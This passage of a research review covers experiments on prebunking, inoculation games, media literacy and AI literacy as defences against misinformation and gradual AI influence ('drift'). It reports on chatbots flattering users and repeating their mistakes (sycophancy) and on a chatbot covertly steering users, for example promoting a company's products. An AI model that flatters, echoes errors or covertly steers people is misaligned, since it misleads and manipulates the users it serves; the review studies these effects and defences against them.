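*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) measured what people believed, which is closer to what matters for AI influence. In the two weeks before the 2024 US presidential election, 5,432 registered voters received either prebunking material or material on an unrelated election topic. GPT-4o wrote all of it, and about nine in ten participants received it through a chatbot conversation rather than an article. Everyone then read two published articles promoting rumors, either about non-citizens voting or about dead and impossibly old people on the voter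 rolls. After the election, 4,385 of the participants answered the questions about their beliefs again.

Prebunking lowered agreement with the rumors by a small amount, 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10. At the follow-up one to three weeks later, about 60% of that effect remained (0.20 points). Agreement with rumors on the topic a person had not been assigned fell more, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 points at the follow-up.

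Trust in the national vote count rose by 0.16 points at first, but at follow-up the gain was indistinguishable from zero. Linegar and colleagues attribute this largely to the election result, because Republicans became much more trusting once their candidate had won, and a shift that large could hide a small effect of training. The election result cannot be the whole explanation, because the gain also faded in an earlier experiment that ended before the election. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) reports that among 4,293 voters, the effect on rumors was smaller but still present a week later, while the gain in trust was no longer significant.

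In the 2026 paper, voters read the prebunking and the rumors in the same session, and the follow-up survey only asked for their opinions again. The result shows that a belief protected on one day stays somewhat different for a week or more, but not that those voters could have resisted a new rumor at that point. The climate experiment is the better test of lasting resistance because people saw the misinformation after the delay.

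AI could make boosters much easier to produce. In the 2024 experiment, articles written entirely by AI worked about as well as those that humans had reviewed. A campaign could answer each new rumor within hours if somebody notices it.

### Short campaigns and constant exposure

How much fading matters depends on when the influence arrives. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a course blocks 50% of an AI system's influence on the day it ends, and that this protection halves every 30 days. It is then 25% after one month, 12.5% after two and less than 1% after six. The average protection over a period of *T* days is:

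average = 50% × 30 ÷ (*T* × ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−*T*/30))

where ln 2 is about 0.693. If someone runs a two-week persuasion campaign straight after the course, the average is about 43%, so fading hardly matters. If the same total influence arrives evenly over a year, the average is only about 6%.

Now suppose that each booster restores protection to 50%:

| Boosters | Average protection over a year |
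|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Every 90 days | 21% |
| Every 30 days | 36% |
| Every 7 days | 46% |

A monthly booster makes the training about six times as useful against constant exposure. It would add nothing against the two-week campaign, which ends before the first booster is due.

Election officials know when an election will take place and can schedule prebunking just before it. Drift can happen whenever people use the system, so prebunking can't be timed this way. It also can't be timed for steering that continues all year, such as a company quietly promoting its products through a chatbot. The company benefits when users forget what prebunking taught them.

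The 6% figure depends heavily on the invented rate of fading. In the fifth experiment of Maertens and colleagues, 78% of the video's effect remained after 29 days. At a constant rate, the effect would halve about every 80 days, and the yearly average without boosters would be 15%. But those participants had taken a test right after the video, and the text lost about half its effect in eight days. Forgetting may also slow as people receive more boosters. In their reply to the reviewers, the team predicted that more than five boosters would probably make protection last for many months. Nobody in these experiments received more than one, so this is a guess, though a reasonable one given how memory usually works.

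A monthly schedule also depends on people coming back. By the 29-day test, the climate experiment had lost 48% of its participants and the fifth experiment 60%, although all of them received rewards for taking part. AI can make boosters easy to write, but people without that incentive would presumably be even less likely to complete one every month.

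## Transfer to new cases, and discernment versus suspicion

A lesson that people remember perfectly is of little use if it doesn't apply to what they meet next. Prebunking gives people a handful of examples and hopes that they will generalize. They could do so in several ways, which researchers do not always keep apart:

- **New claims.** Someone who learned about false dichotomies from *Star Wars* spots one in a post about taxes.
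- **Untaught techniques.** The same person also gets better at spotting fake experts, which the video never mentioned.
- **Other kinds of influence.** The person notices that months of talking to a chatbot have changed their taste in books.

There is a lot of evidence on transfer to new claims, a little on transfer to untaught techniques, and almost none on transfer to other kinds of influence. Protection against AI drift would require this last kind of transfer. Even the evidence on new claims is disputed, because people can catch more falsehoods just by becoming more suspicious of everything.

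### Catching more by flagging more

Suppose a course teaches people to flag false posts. In this invented example, they flag 70% of false posts before the course and mistakenly flag 30% of true ones. Afterwards they flag 80% of false posts but also 42% of true ones, so their rate of mistaken flags rises more than their rate of correct ones.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work with radar operators in the Second World War, separates two things that might have changed. It assumes that every post strikes the reader as more or less suspicious. False posts seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so the reader picks a cutoff and flags everything above it. Discernment is the distance between the two groups, written *d*′ ("d-prime"). Response bias is the position of the cutoff, written *c*. If the impressions in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the two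 percentages are enough to calculate both:

*d*′ = *z*(share of false posts flagged) − *z*(share of true posts flagged)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(share of false posts flagged) + *z*(share of true posts flagged)]

Here *z* turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(70%) is 0.524.

| | Before the course | After the course |
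|---|---|---|
| False posts flagged | 70% | 80% |
| True posts flagged | 30% | 42% |
| Discernment (*d*′) | 0.524 − (−0.524) = 1.05 | 0.842 − (−0.202) = 1.04 |
| Response bias (*c*) | 0.00 | −0.32 |

The course did not improve discernment. People only lowered their cutoff, so they now flag posts more readily, as the negative *c* indicates.

This could easily do more harm than good, because most of what people read is true. If 50 posts in 1,000 are false, the course helps people catch 5 more of them but also leads them to wrongly flag 114 more true ones. People also don't seem especially gullible to begin with. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, collected 303 results from 67 papers, and in 203 of them people made more errors on true news than on false news, though usually just slightly more.

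The gap between the two percentages can be a misleading measure of discernment. If the same people became suspicious enough to flag 95% of false posts, they would also flag about 72% of true ones. The gap would shrink from 40 points to 23 with no change in discernment. A safer measure uses people's ratings on a scale and tries every possible cutoff. This produces a curve, and the area under it is the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen true post as more believable than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing would score 50%. In the invented example, the figure is about 77% both before and after the course.

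### The dispute over the games

Much of the early evidence for transfer to new claims came from the Bad News game. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) reports a randomized test in which players rated misleading headlines that differed from those in the game as less reliable, with an effect size of 0.60. Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2024) found that the game worked about equally well on misleading headlines from publishers on the player's own political side.

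Those headlines were invented. In *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) instead had 1,216 players rate real posts before and after the game. Ratings of the misleading posts fell by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.37). Ratings of real news also fell, but only by 0.17 points, so the gap between the two widened and the team reported a small improvement in discernment.

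In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) used the area under the curve to reanalyze five studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID-19. They found no improvement in discernment where the true and false items were comparable. Players had become more inclined to call news false, whether it was true or not.

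Two years later, *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) listed the reanalyzed results for Bad News. The table shows four of them as effect sizes for the change after playing.

| Experiment | People | Gain in discernment | Gain in suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluation of the game (2019) | About 14,200 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Basol and colleagues | 198 | 0.09 (could be chance) | 0.47 |
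| Roozenbeek and colleagues, real posts | 1,216 | 0.02 (could be chance) | 0.37 |
| Adults from Indian universities (2023) | 1,002 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The critics offered an explanation for each of the two exceptions. In the 2019 evaluation, the true headlines were so well known that players rated them near the top of the scale before they started. In the Indian study, everyone saw the same headlines in the same order, so the later ones may have been easier to judge. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the Indian study with 150 people and swapped the two sets of headlines for half of the participants. The gain in discernment disappeared, but so did the overall gain in suspicion. With so few participants, they could have missed a small effect of either kind.

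The inoculation researchers have replied in several ways. Roozenbeek and colleagues had argued in their 2022 paper that a small drop in trust in real news was no cause for alarm, because players still rated real news as reliable and nobody should treat any single headline as certain. That is a fair argument for mild skepticism, but it doesn't show that the game teaches a skill.

Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, took the criticism more seriously and changed the games. After playing, people rated headlines, guessed which technique each one used, if any, and learned whether they were right. In two randomized experiments with 191 and 321 people, those who got this feedback judged both misinformation and real news more accurately a week later. The team then added feedback to the public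 versions of the games, where it helped mainly with real news. Seabrooke and colleagues list tiny gains in discernment for the Bad News versions, between 0.06 and 0.19. But in the largest of these experiments, suspicion rose by only 0.16 among players who got feedback, compared with 0.35 among those who didn't.

*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious. An earlier review, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, found that inoculated people were slightly more willing to share real information (*d* = 0.09), which is weak evidence that inoculation doesn't make people distrust everything.

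*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* uses the same statistical theory but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Across 30 experiments with 30,530 people, neither inoculation nor media literacy training improved discernment, and both made people more likely to call information false. Paying people for correct answers improved discernment without making them more suspicious, which suggests that many people can judge news better than they usually bother to.

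The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that all 33 experiments in the favorable analysis came from one extended research group. If those experiments share a flaw, such as using misinformation that is unrealistically easy to recognize as false, pooling them will not remove it. Stafford still became more confident in inoculation after reading the analysis, which seems reasonable given its 37,000 participants.

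### Manipulative and false are different things

Part of the disagreement may come from how the tests are designed. In many inoculation experiments, the "bad" posts are invented to display the technique being taught and the "good" ones are neutral, so anyone who has learned the technique will do better. Outside the laboratory, however, true claims can also be emotional, and false ones can be calm.

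*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports the five experiments cited in *AI Watchdog*, which were designed around this problem. The researchers based their headlines on real examples of true and false news and varied whether each used emotional manipulation, so a headline could be true and manipulative or false and calm. They could therefore show that their video taught people to spot manipulation but not falsehood. Stephan Lewandowsky co-authored both this paper and the favorable meta-analysis, so the dispute is not simply between two camps.

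Discernment improved only when the team added an accuracy prompt, which gets people thinking about whether content is true, and the gain came from stronger belief in true headlines. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the researchers explain this by people's tendency to overlook accuracy when they use social media. On that account, the video shows people what manipulation looks like, and the prompt reminds them to judge accuracy, which is a separate task.

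Roozenbeek and colleagues could reasonably reply that their game is meant to teach people to recognize manipulation, not to judge what is true, and that a true headline can still manipulate. This favors the game as a defense against AI steering, because a chatbot can push a product using only true statements. But if the goal is to recognize manipulation, a study needs to compare manipulative content with fair content and check that people don't start seeing manipulation in the fair content.

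### Antisemitic tropes and unrelated posts

PERIL, a lab at American University that studies extremism, tested transfer to new topics in two randomized studies, reported in its *Countering Antisemitic Manipulation Online* (2026). Each video used an antisemitic trope to teach one technique, and viewers then looked for that technique in a post unrelated to antisemitism. The Holocaust denial video, for example, taught "manufactured doubt", the use of misleading questions to undermine settled facts.

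In the Holocaust video study of 2,394 adults, 72% of viewers caught the technique right after watching, versus 43% of the comparison group, who watched nothing. About four and a half weeks later, the figures were 75% and 63%. The gap shrank from 29 points to 12 because the comparison group improved, perhaps from taking the test repeatedly.

A study with 3,698 adults covered three other techniques:

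| Technique taught | Caught it without a video | Caught it after the video |
|---|---|---|
| Scapegoating | 43% | 73% |
| False causation | 23% | 58% |
| Collective blame | 66% | 87% |

These large gains are good evidence that people can apply a technique to a new topic within minutes of learning it. PERIL says a stricter check showed that viewers were not simply calling everything manipulative, but its brief gives no figures for that check. The comparison group watched nothing, so some of the gain may come from having just heard the technique described.

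PERIL goes too far when it concludes that inoculating people against one type of hate helps protect them against all types. Viewers searched a single post for the technique they had just learned. They might do no better against a hateful post that used a different technique.

The collective-blame video raised recognition of the technique by 21 points, but also made the trope it was attacking seem slightly more credible. PERIL got the same result when it retested the video and when it tried a changed script. So people can get better at naming a technique while moving toward the belief it promotes. If PERIL had tested only recognition, the video would have looked like a success.

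### Techniques that nobody taught

In a second experiment, Roozenbeek and colleagues also tested whether the training transferred to untaught techniques. They had 968 players of Bad News judge false headlines that did not explicitly use any of the game's six techniques. Ratings fell by only 0.11 points on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.10), compared with 0.35 points for the posts that used taught techniques.

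Even that small effect is doubtful. Half of the players saw one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, and the other half saw the sets in the opposite order. Ratings of false headlines fell in only one order. Ratings of true headlines fell in that order and rose in the other, so one set was probably more believable from the start. The researchers acknowledge this and say that a proper test would teach people one technique, such as conspiracy theories, and then test them on an entirely different one, such as impersonation.

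Training can have narrow effects even within one topic. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* tested an inoculation that focused on accuracy. In exploratory analyses, it made people slightly better at judging false statements that favored delaying climate action (an effect of about 0.11), but no better at judging false statements that supported climate action. That is a poor result if the goal is a general skill of spotting falsehoods, though it might be acceptable for a campaign meant only to counter climate denial.

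One way around the problem is to teach nearly every technique. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a language model list the persuasion techniques in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. They sorted the techniques into 13 groups, which cover more than 99.9% of the claims. Appeals to authority and to emotion were the most common, each appearing in about 65% of claims. Conspiracy theories, fabricated information and appeals to fear tended to appear together.

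The researchers turned this "playbook" into a briefing and tested it in a preregistered experiment with 749 American adults. People who got the full briefing read about the 13 groups, practiced on three claims, and read a reminder that a persuasion strategy does not by itself make a claim false. Everyone then rated how believable 20 claims were on a seven-point scale. Seven were true, and an AI system had written the 13 false ones.

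On average, the briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which could easily be chance, so the main prediction failed. The gap widened by 0.42 points for claims on topics people found unfamiliar, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.80, but hardly changed for familiar ones (0.04). An accuracy prompt alone barely widened the gap for unfamiliar claims (0.07).

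The briefing did not make people more suspicious of true claims, which received an average rating between 5.08 and 5.09 whichever briefing people had read. The area under the curve, which a general shift in suspicion would not raise, went from 76% to 80%. This is a better pattern than most of the game studies produced, and the reminder may be part of the reason. When the researchers gave the same material without the reminder to an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rated true claims lower than before but false claims about the same.

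The gain on unfamiliar claims is plausible, because people who know the facts have less need for clues about style, but the evidence for it is weak. Participants reported how familiar each topic was only after the briefing, which may have affected their answers. Only 85% of people finished the strategy briefings, compared with 92% in the other groups, so those who stayed may have been more motivated. When explaining their ratings of false claims, they named a taught strategy only 4.1% of the time, compared with 1.3% for people who had no briefing.

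A technique is a useful warning sign only if it is more common in false claims than in true ones, and the playbook doesn't show whether that is so. More than three-quarters of the claims that fact-checkers review are false or misleading, so the collection shows how often false claims appeal to authority or fear, but not how often ordinary true claims do. A doctor's accurate warning about measles appeals to both. Seabrooke and colleagues make the same criticism of Bad News, which teaches players to watch for polarizing language even though reputable newspapers use it too.

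### From posts to conversations, and to drift

None of these experiments trained people on posts and then tested them in a conversation with a chatbot, so even transfer to another medium is still a guess. It is a fairly reasonable guess when the chatbot uses a familiar technique, such as a false dichotomy, which is the same trick in a chat window as in a headline.

Transfer to another kind of influence is a much bigger step. In their meta-analysis, Banas and Rains found "umbrella protection" against new arguments attacking a belief that the treatment had already defended. Komissarov cites this finding to support his plan to apply inoculation to AI, but it doesn't show whether people who learn to resist arguments will also notice when they rely too much on an AI system. The experiment on New Year's resolutions in *Inoculating Resolve* comes closer, since other people's arguments are not the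 only threat to a resolution, and it found no protection.

Signal detection shows why drift is so hard to train for. If each of a chatbot's replies nudges a user's views slightly but looks just like a harmless reply, the two bell curves coincide and *d*′ is zero. The user can then catch more of the nudges only by distrusting more replies overall, including good ones, and even excellent training on individual replies would not help. A pattern might show up over hundreds of replies, as the rise of "delve" showed up over hundreds of thousands of podcast episodes. Users would have to look for it in their own past writing and choices, and none of the games, videos or briefings teaches them to do that.

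## Media literacy and AI literacy courses

Inoculation prepares people for a specific false claim or familiar trick that somebody has foreseen. A media literacy course is usually longer and teaches a broader skill that isn't tied to a particular attack. Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025), in *Combatting the Misinformation Crisis*, extend this skill beyond judging media messages to creating them and acting on them. Students might learn how newsrooms choose stories, how advertisers appeal to them, or how to read "laterally", which means leaving a web page to find out what others say about its source. Such courses ought to work better against AI drift than inoculation does, because people can use a general habit of checking even when nobody has predicted what will need checking.

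The line between inoculation and media literacy courses is blurry in practice. Droog and colleagues count inoculation as one form of media literacy training, and much of what researchers test as media literacy training is too short to be a course. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) lists examples ranging from a minute spent reading a tweet to a one-hour session. Schools in Finland and New Jersey include media literacy in the curriculum, but Amar and colleagues found almost no rigorous tests of long classroom programs.

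### Skills improve more than behavior

Media literacy training had an average effect of *d* = 0.37 across 51 interventions, with outcomes ranging from knowledge to behavior, and training with more sessions had larger effects. Newer meta-analyses focus on misinformation. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* pooled 49 experiments with 81,155 people and found that training generally helped. *Can Media Literacy Intervention Improve Fake News Credibility Assessment?* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also found a benefit across 33 studies with 36,256 people.

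Some of this benefit may just be general suspicion of news. The less favorable of the two meta-analyses on inoculation drew that conclusion about media literacy training as well as inoculation. Altay and Pfänder point out in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* that researchers have usually measured the gap between ratings of true and false news, which can't rule out added suspicion.

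Teaching people to spot falsehoods may not reliably change their attitudes. Droog and colleagues reviewed 80 experiments and found that most of the training improved detection, but its effects on attitudes were inconsistent. They connect this to the "continued influence effect", in which people know that a claim is false but are still swayed by it. Fransen and colleagues raised the same problem about prebunking.

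Another possibility is that people already have the skill but don't use it. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, the published version of Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis, found that people rated true news as far more accurate than false news (*d* = 1.12) when researchers asked them to judge. Outside experiments, people usually get no such prompt. In *Moving Beyond Willpower*, Goodsett (2026) argues that fact-checking lessons depend on students having the willpower to check a claim when they meet it. She would rather help students rearrange their information sources in advance so that less bad material reaches them. That seems sensible for news, but it is harder to do with a chatbot, which writes each answer on the spot.

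### A few minutes or fourteen weeks

Guess, Lerner and colleagues tested a very light intervention in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (2020). People in the United States and India read tips on spotting false news, closely modeled on a campaign that had run in 14 countries. The gap between their ratings of mainstream and false headlines widened by 26.5% in the American sample and by 17.5% in a highly educated online sample in India. The tips lowered belief in both kinds of headline, but more for the false ones. Similar advice isn't always this selective. In *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News*, health tips made American adults doubt accurate stories as well as inaccurate ones.

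Amar and colleagues tested much more intensive training in Bihar, India's poorest state. They recruited 13,592 students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages and randomly chose which villages would get a course on misinformation. The course consisted of four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks, with homework, and used only health examples. Students practiced judging sources, learned about psychological biases and acted out a family dinner at which a parent shares a false claim. In the other villages, students took an equally long course in conversational English, so extra class time alone should not explain any difference between the groups.

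The table compares four Indian experiments. Badrinathan tested the one-hour session on 1,224 people during the 2019 elections, in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*. The results for that session and for the face-to-face tips are as Amar and colleagues report them.

| Training in India | Length | Gain in discernment (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Tips, online | A few minutes | 0.11 |
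| Tips, face to face | A few minutes | None detected |
| One session, face to face | 1 hour | None detected |
| Bihar course | 6 hours over 14 weeks | 0.32 soon afterwards, 0.26 after four months |

Four months after the Bihar course, a random subsample of 2,059 students also judged political stories from the 2024 election campaign. Students who had taken the course did better on these too, by 0.31, although it had avoided politics. Their parents were also better at judging health claims. This is some of the best evidence that the effects of training can last and carry over to new topics. The course cost about $4.84 per student.

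Some of the gain may still come from general suspicion. The true health statements were very easy (one was that smoking causes lung cancer), and nearly everyone believed them. If students initially believed 95% of true statements and 60% of false ones, a slight increase in skepticism could lower belief in the false statements to 50% but in the true ones only to about 92%, assuming the bell curves of signal detection. The gap would widen by 7 points even though nobody had become better at telling true statements from false ones. Belief in true statements did fall slightly right after the course, though the fall was no longer detectable four months later.

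Behavior changed less. The researchers offered students a lottery for either a newspaper or an entertainment magazine subscription, and invited them to become "truth ambassadors" who would help dispel rumors in their community. The course had no detectable effect on these choices overall, although boys became more willing to act. Most students had already given the most favorable answers, so they had little room to improve. Amar and colleagues wanted to measure whether students got vaccinated but couldn't get the data.

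Politics alone can't explain why Badrinathan's one-hour session failed, since students in the six-hour Bihar course improved on political stories as well. The difference in length may not fully explain it either, because the Bihar course also had the backing of a government agency, carefully selected teachers, classmates to talk to and a certificate at the end. Its teachers came from a different pool than the English teachers, so some of the effect may come from better teaching. Students who attended only one session showed no benefit, but those who kept coming were probably keener. Amar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the hours from that of the rest of the course. According to Schoenberger in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, a follow-up in Brazilian schools will compare two ways of teaching.

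The amount of training probably matters, at least where people have little experience judging online information. The American results show that a few minutes of training can have some effect where people have more experience, though perhaps mostly by reminding them to use skills they already have.

### Three things an AI user could know

AI literacy training ranges from university courses to one-paragraph warnings. It is easy to lump together three different things that it might teach. Consider someone who has spent three months discussing a business plan with an encouraging chatbot:

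- **Knowing that AI errs.** They know that chatbots make mistakes and flatter people.
- **Spotting an error.** They see that the chatbot's sales forecast counts the same customers twice.
- **Noticing a change in oneself.** They realize that they have become much surer of the plan, although they have learned little that supports it.

People can know for years that AI makes mistakes without ever spotting one. Recognizing drift means noticing a change in oneself, and spotting mistakes doesn't guarantee that, because encouragement can make people overconfident without containing a false statement.

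### A short lesson in doubting ChatGPT

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested whether telling people about AI errors helps them spot such errors. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian high school students to read either a general introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it well. Students spent about four minutes on the longer text. All the students then worked on eight math puzzles, each with a solution from ChatGPT that they could accept or reject. Half of the solutions were wrong.

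| | Introduction only | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted ChatGPT's wrong answers | 56% | 49% (could be chance) |
| Rejected ChatGPT's right answers | 19% | 37% |

The lesson nearly doubled the share of good advice that students rejected. With right and wrong answers weighted equally, students who had the full lesson chose correctly 57% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, so extra thought seems to have been associated with general doubt more than with better judgment.

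The experiment had only 36 students, so it could easily have missed a useful reduction in over-reliance. Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce people's reliance on wrong advice from other AI systems. Their students said the lesson had taught them about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they reported learning little more about its limitations than the comparison group did. They may well have known already that ChatGPT makes mistakes. They needed a way to find the mistake in each specific puzzle, which a general text can't provide.

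Other experiments have also made people more doubtful without improving their judgment. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, from the German research center TRR 318, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with help from an AI system that got steadily worse. Urging them to be skeptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

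*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested the effect of informing people about the risks of using chatbots for health questions. This information lowered people's trust (*d* = −0.45), and trust fell more among people with less AI literacy. Only those who already scored well on a test of AI literacy became more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. People can be confident about this and still be wrong, so their increased confidence is little evidence that they got better at spotting errors.

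### A workshop that worked

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, got better results with a longer lesson built around practice. Pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school attended a two-hour workshop where they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed. The researchers compared 76 pupils who had attended the workshop with 40 who had not.

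Workshop pupils accepted 52% of the inadequate prompts, compared with 67% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their own final answers scored 11.4 out of 20 on average, compared with 10.3.

Unlike the Estonian students, these pupils don't seem to have become indiscriminately suspicious. They rejected slightly more of the good prompts than the comparison group did, but the difference could be chance. Replacing a good prompt led to worse answers only among pupils who hadn't taken the workshop, so the workshop seems to have helped pupils act usefully on their doubts.

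The school timetable, rather than random assignment, decided which classes attended, and the analysis left out 27 workshop pupils who missed the test, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. The study also does not show what happens after two days. Clerc and colleagues say they did not try to teach pupils to detect sycophancy, check facts against outside sources or decide when not to use AI. The pupils learned to handle a chatbot that gives poor answers to vague questions, which is easier than handling one that gives pleasing answers to everything.

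### Lessons about sycophancy

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 adults with little experience of chatbots to rank items by usefulness in imaginary survival situations. Participants made their own ranking, discussed it with GPT-4o and then gave a final answer. They did this twice before a lesson and twice after it.

All participants watched a short video about AI and its tendency to agree with users. One group then learned five general rules for writing clear prompts. The other learned to watch for agreement and to use five strategies against it, including leaving their assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and asking for evidence.

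Sycophancy mattered in the conversations because people who began with worse rankings got worse advice. The more of their mistakes the chatbot repeated, the worse their final answers were.

After the sycophancy lesson, the chatbot became less likely than in the other group to put a wrong item exactly where the user had put it. But it repeated users' wrong items about as often as before, and neither lesson detectably improved the final rankings. Koyuturk and colleagues say the lesson improved the chatbot's advice, which goes somewhat beyond their results, because they report less copying but not more accurate recommendations. On a related measure, the chatbot's ordering of wrong items had matched the users' more closely in the sycophancy group than in the other group before the lesson, so some of the later drop may be a return to normal.

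Every participant heard about sycophancy, so the experiment can't show whether hearing about it helps. It does suggest that adding detailed strategies to a short introduction brings little benefit. The experiment measured what the chatbot recommended and what users finally answered, but not whether users noticed the chatbot agreeing with them.

Asking for evidence, one of the strategies in the sycophancy lesson, may backfire. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined how physicians used AI advice with citations. The table shows how they responded when they initially disagreed with the AI.

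| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Resisted incorrect advice | 92% | 35% |

The physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the answer, so the wrong answers with citations may also have been more plausible. Still, if physicians find it hard to resist a wrong answer with a citation, ordinary users who have learned to ask for sources probably will too.

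### Playing the part of a language model

The clearest success against AI persuasion comes from *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026). In a preregistered experiment, 274 American adults either watched a video on the history of AI or spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. Players predicted the next word, imitated model answers and chose the responses that would earn a higher reward. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money without giving a good reason, or recommended "featured" hotels.

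The odds of giving in were 42% lower among players. If half of untrained people give in, about 37% of trained people do. The margin of error is very wide, from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds. Participants also knew that they wouldn't really have to pay.

Players were less likely to give in to each of the three chatbots, including the one collecting for charity, although the differences for individual chatbots were too uncertain to rely on. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may have made players more resistant in general. They also see hints that it made players more discerning, because among people who agreed to pay, players promised more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no good reason for asking. But the game also affected who agreed to pay, so the players and non-players who agreed are not comparable groups.

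It is also unclear whether greater AI literacy made players more resistant. Players rated their own AI literacy higher after the game, but those with higher ratings were no better at resisting. The game included examples of manipulation and had players produce persuasive messages about losing weight, much as Bad News has its players produce misinformation. It may therefore have worked as an inoculation delivered within a lesson about AI. That would be encouraging for defenses against steering, but it gives little reason to expect protection when no one is making a request.

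### Noticing a change in oneself

None of these lessons taught people to notice how AI was changing them. The closest evidence concerns whether people can judge their own performance when using AI. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies, with 246 and 452 people. In the first, participants used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. People did better with AI but overestimated how well they had done, and those with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately.

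In *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a statement from the Finnish research institute HIIT, co-author Robin Welsch suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. Knowing how a language model works could plausibly make people confident that they are using it well. But the study found only a correlation, and nobody in it took a course, so it does not show that teaching AI literacy makes people worse at judging themselves.

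People are only partly aware of how much they rely on AI. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found a correlation of 0.355 between undergraduates' over-reliance on AI and their own sense of it, so their self-assessments accounted for only about 13% of the variation in over-reliance. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found even less awareness. Across five simple tasks, an average of 2.3% of people predicted that they would use AI, but when people did the tasks, between 21% and 54% used it. Using it saved them no detectable time or effort.

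In these studies, people report their scores and habits, which are easier to check than changes in their beliefs or tastes. The table shows what each study of AI users measured.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Kind of knowing |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* | Trust in chatbots, confidence about using them | Knowing that AI errs |
| Puppart and Aru | Accepting or rejecting ChatGPT's answers | Spotting an error |
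| Clerc and colleagues | Judging answers, questioning inadequate ones | Spotting an error |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | Mistakes in the advice and the final answer | Spotting an error, indirectly |
| Physicians with AI advice | Adopting or resisting advice | Spotting an error |
| Fan and colleagues | Self-rated AI literacy, giving in to a request | Knowing how AI works; resisting persuasion |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Accuracy about one's own score | Judging oneself, but not change |
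| *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* | Awareness of one's own over-reliance | Judging oneself, but not change |
| *The efficiency-gain illusion* | Predicted and actual use of AI | Judging oneself, but not change |

The media literacy trials measured how well people could tell false stories from true ones, which is the equivalent of spotting an error. The Bihar course also included a session on biases in students' own thinking, such as favoring information that confirms what they already believe. About two months later, its students were better at judging other people's claims, but they knew no more about these biases than students who had been taught English instead. The questions about biases were abstract, though, and may have missed what the students had learned.

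A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could record people's opinions, give half of them a course, let everyone use a chatbot for two months, and then ask them what they used to think. If the course worked, the people who took it should be better at remembering their earlier opinions and saying which ones had changed.

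## Warnings against persuasion that people recognize

A warning requires less of people than a course does, because they only have to remember that the chatbot may be trying to persuade them. They don't have to find mistakes in its answers or notice how their own views have changed. Studies of warnings therefore directly test whether people can discount influence once they recognize it. Two sets of experiments published in 2026 found that people partly can in political conversations, where a warning cut a chatbot's effect by about half.

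### Why a warning should help

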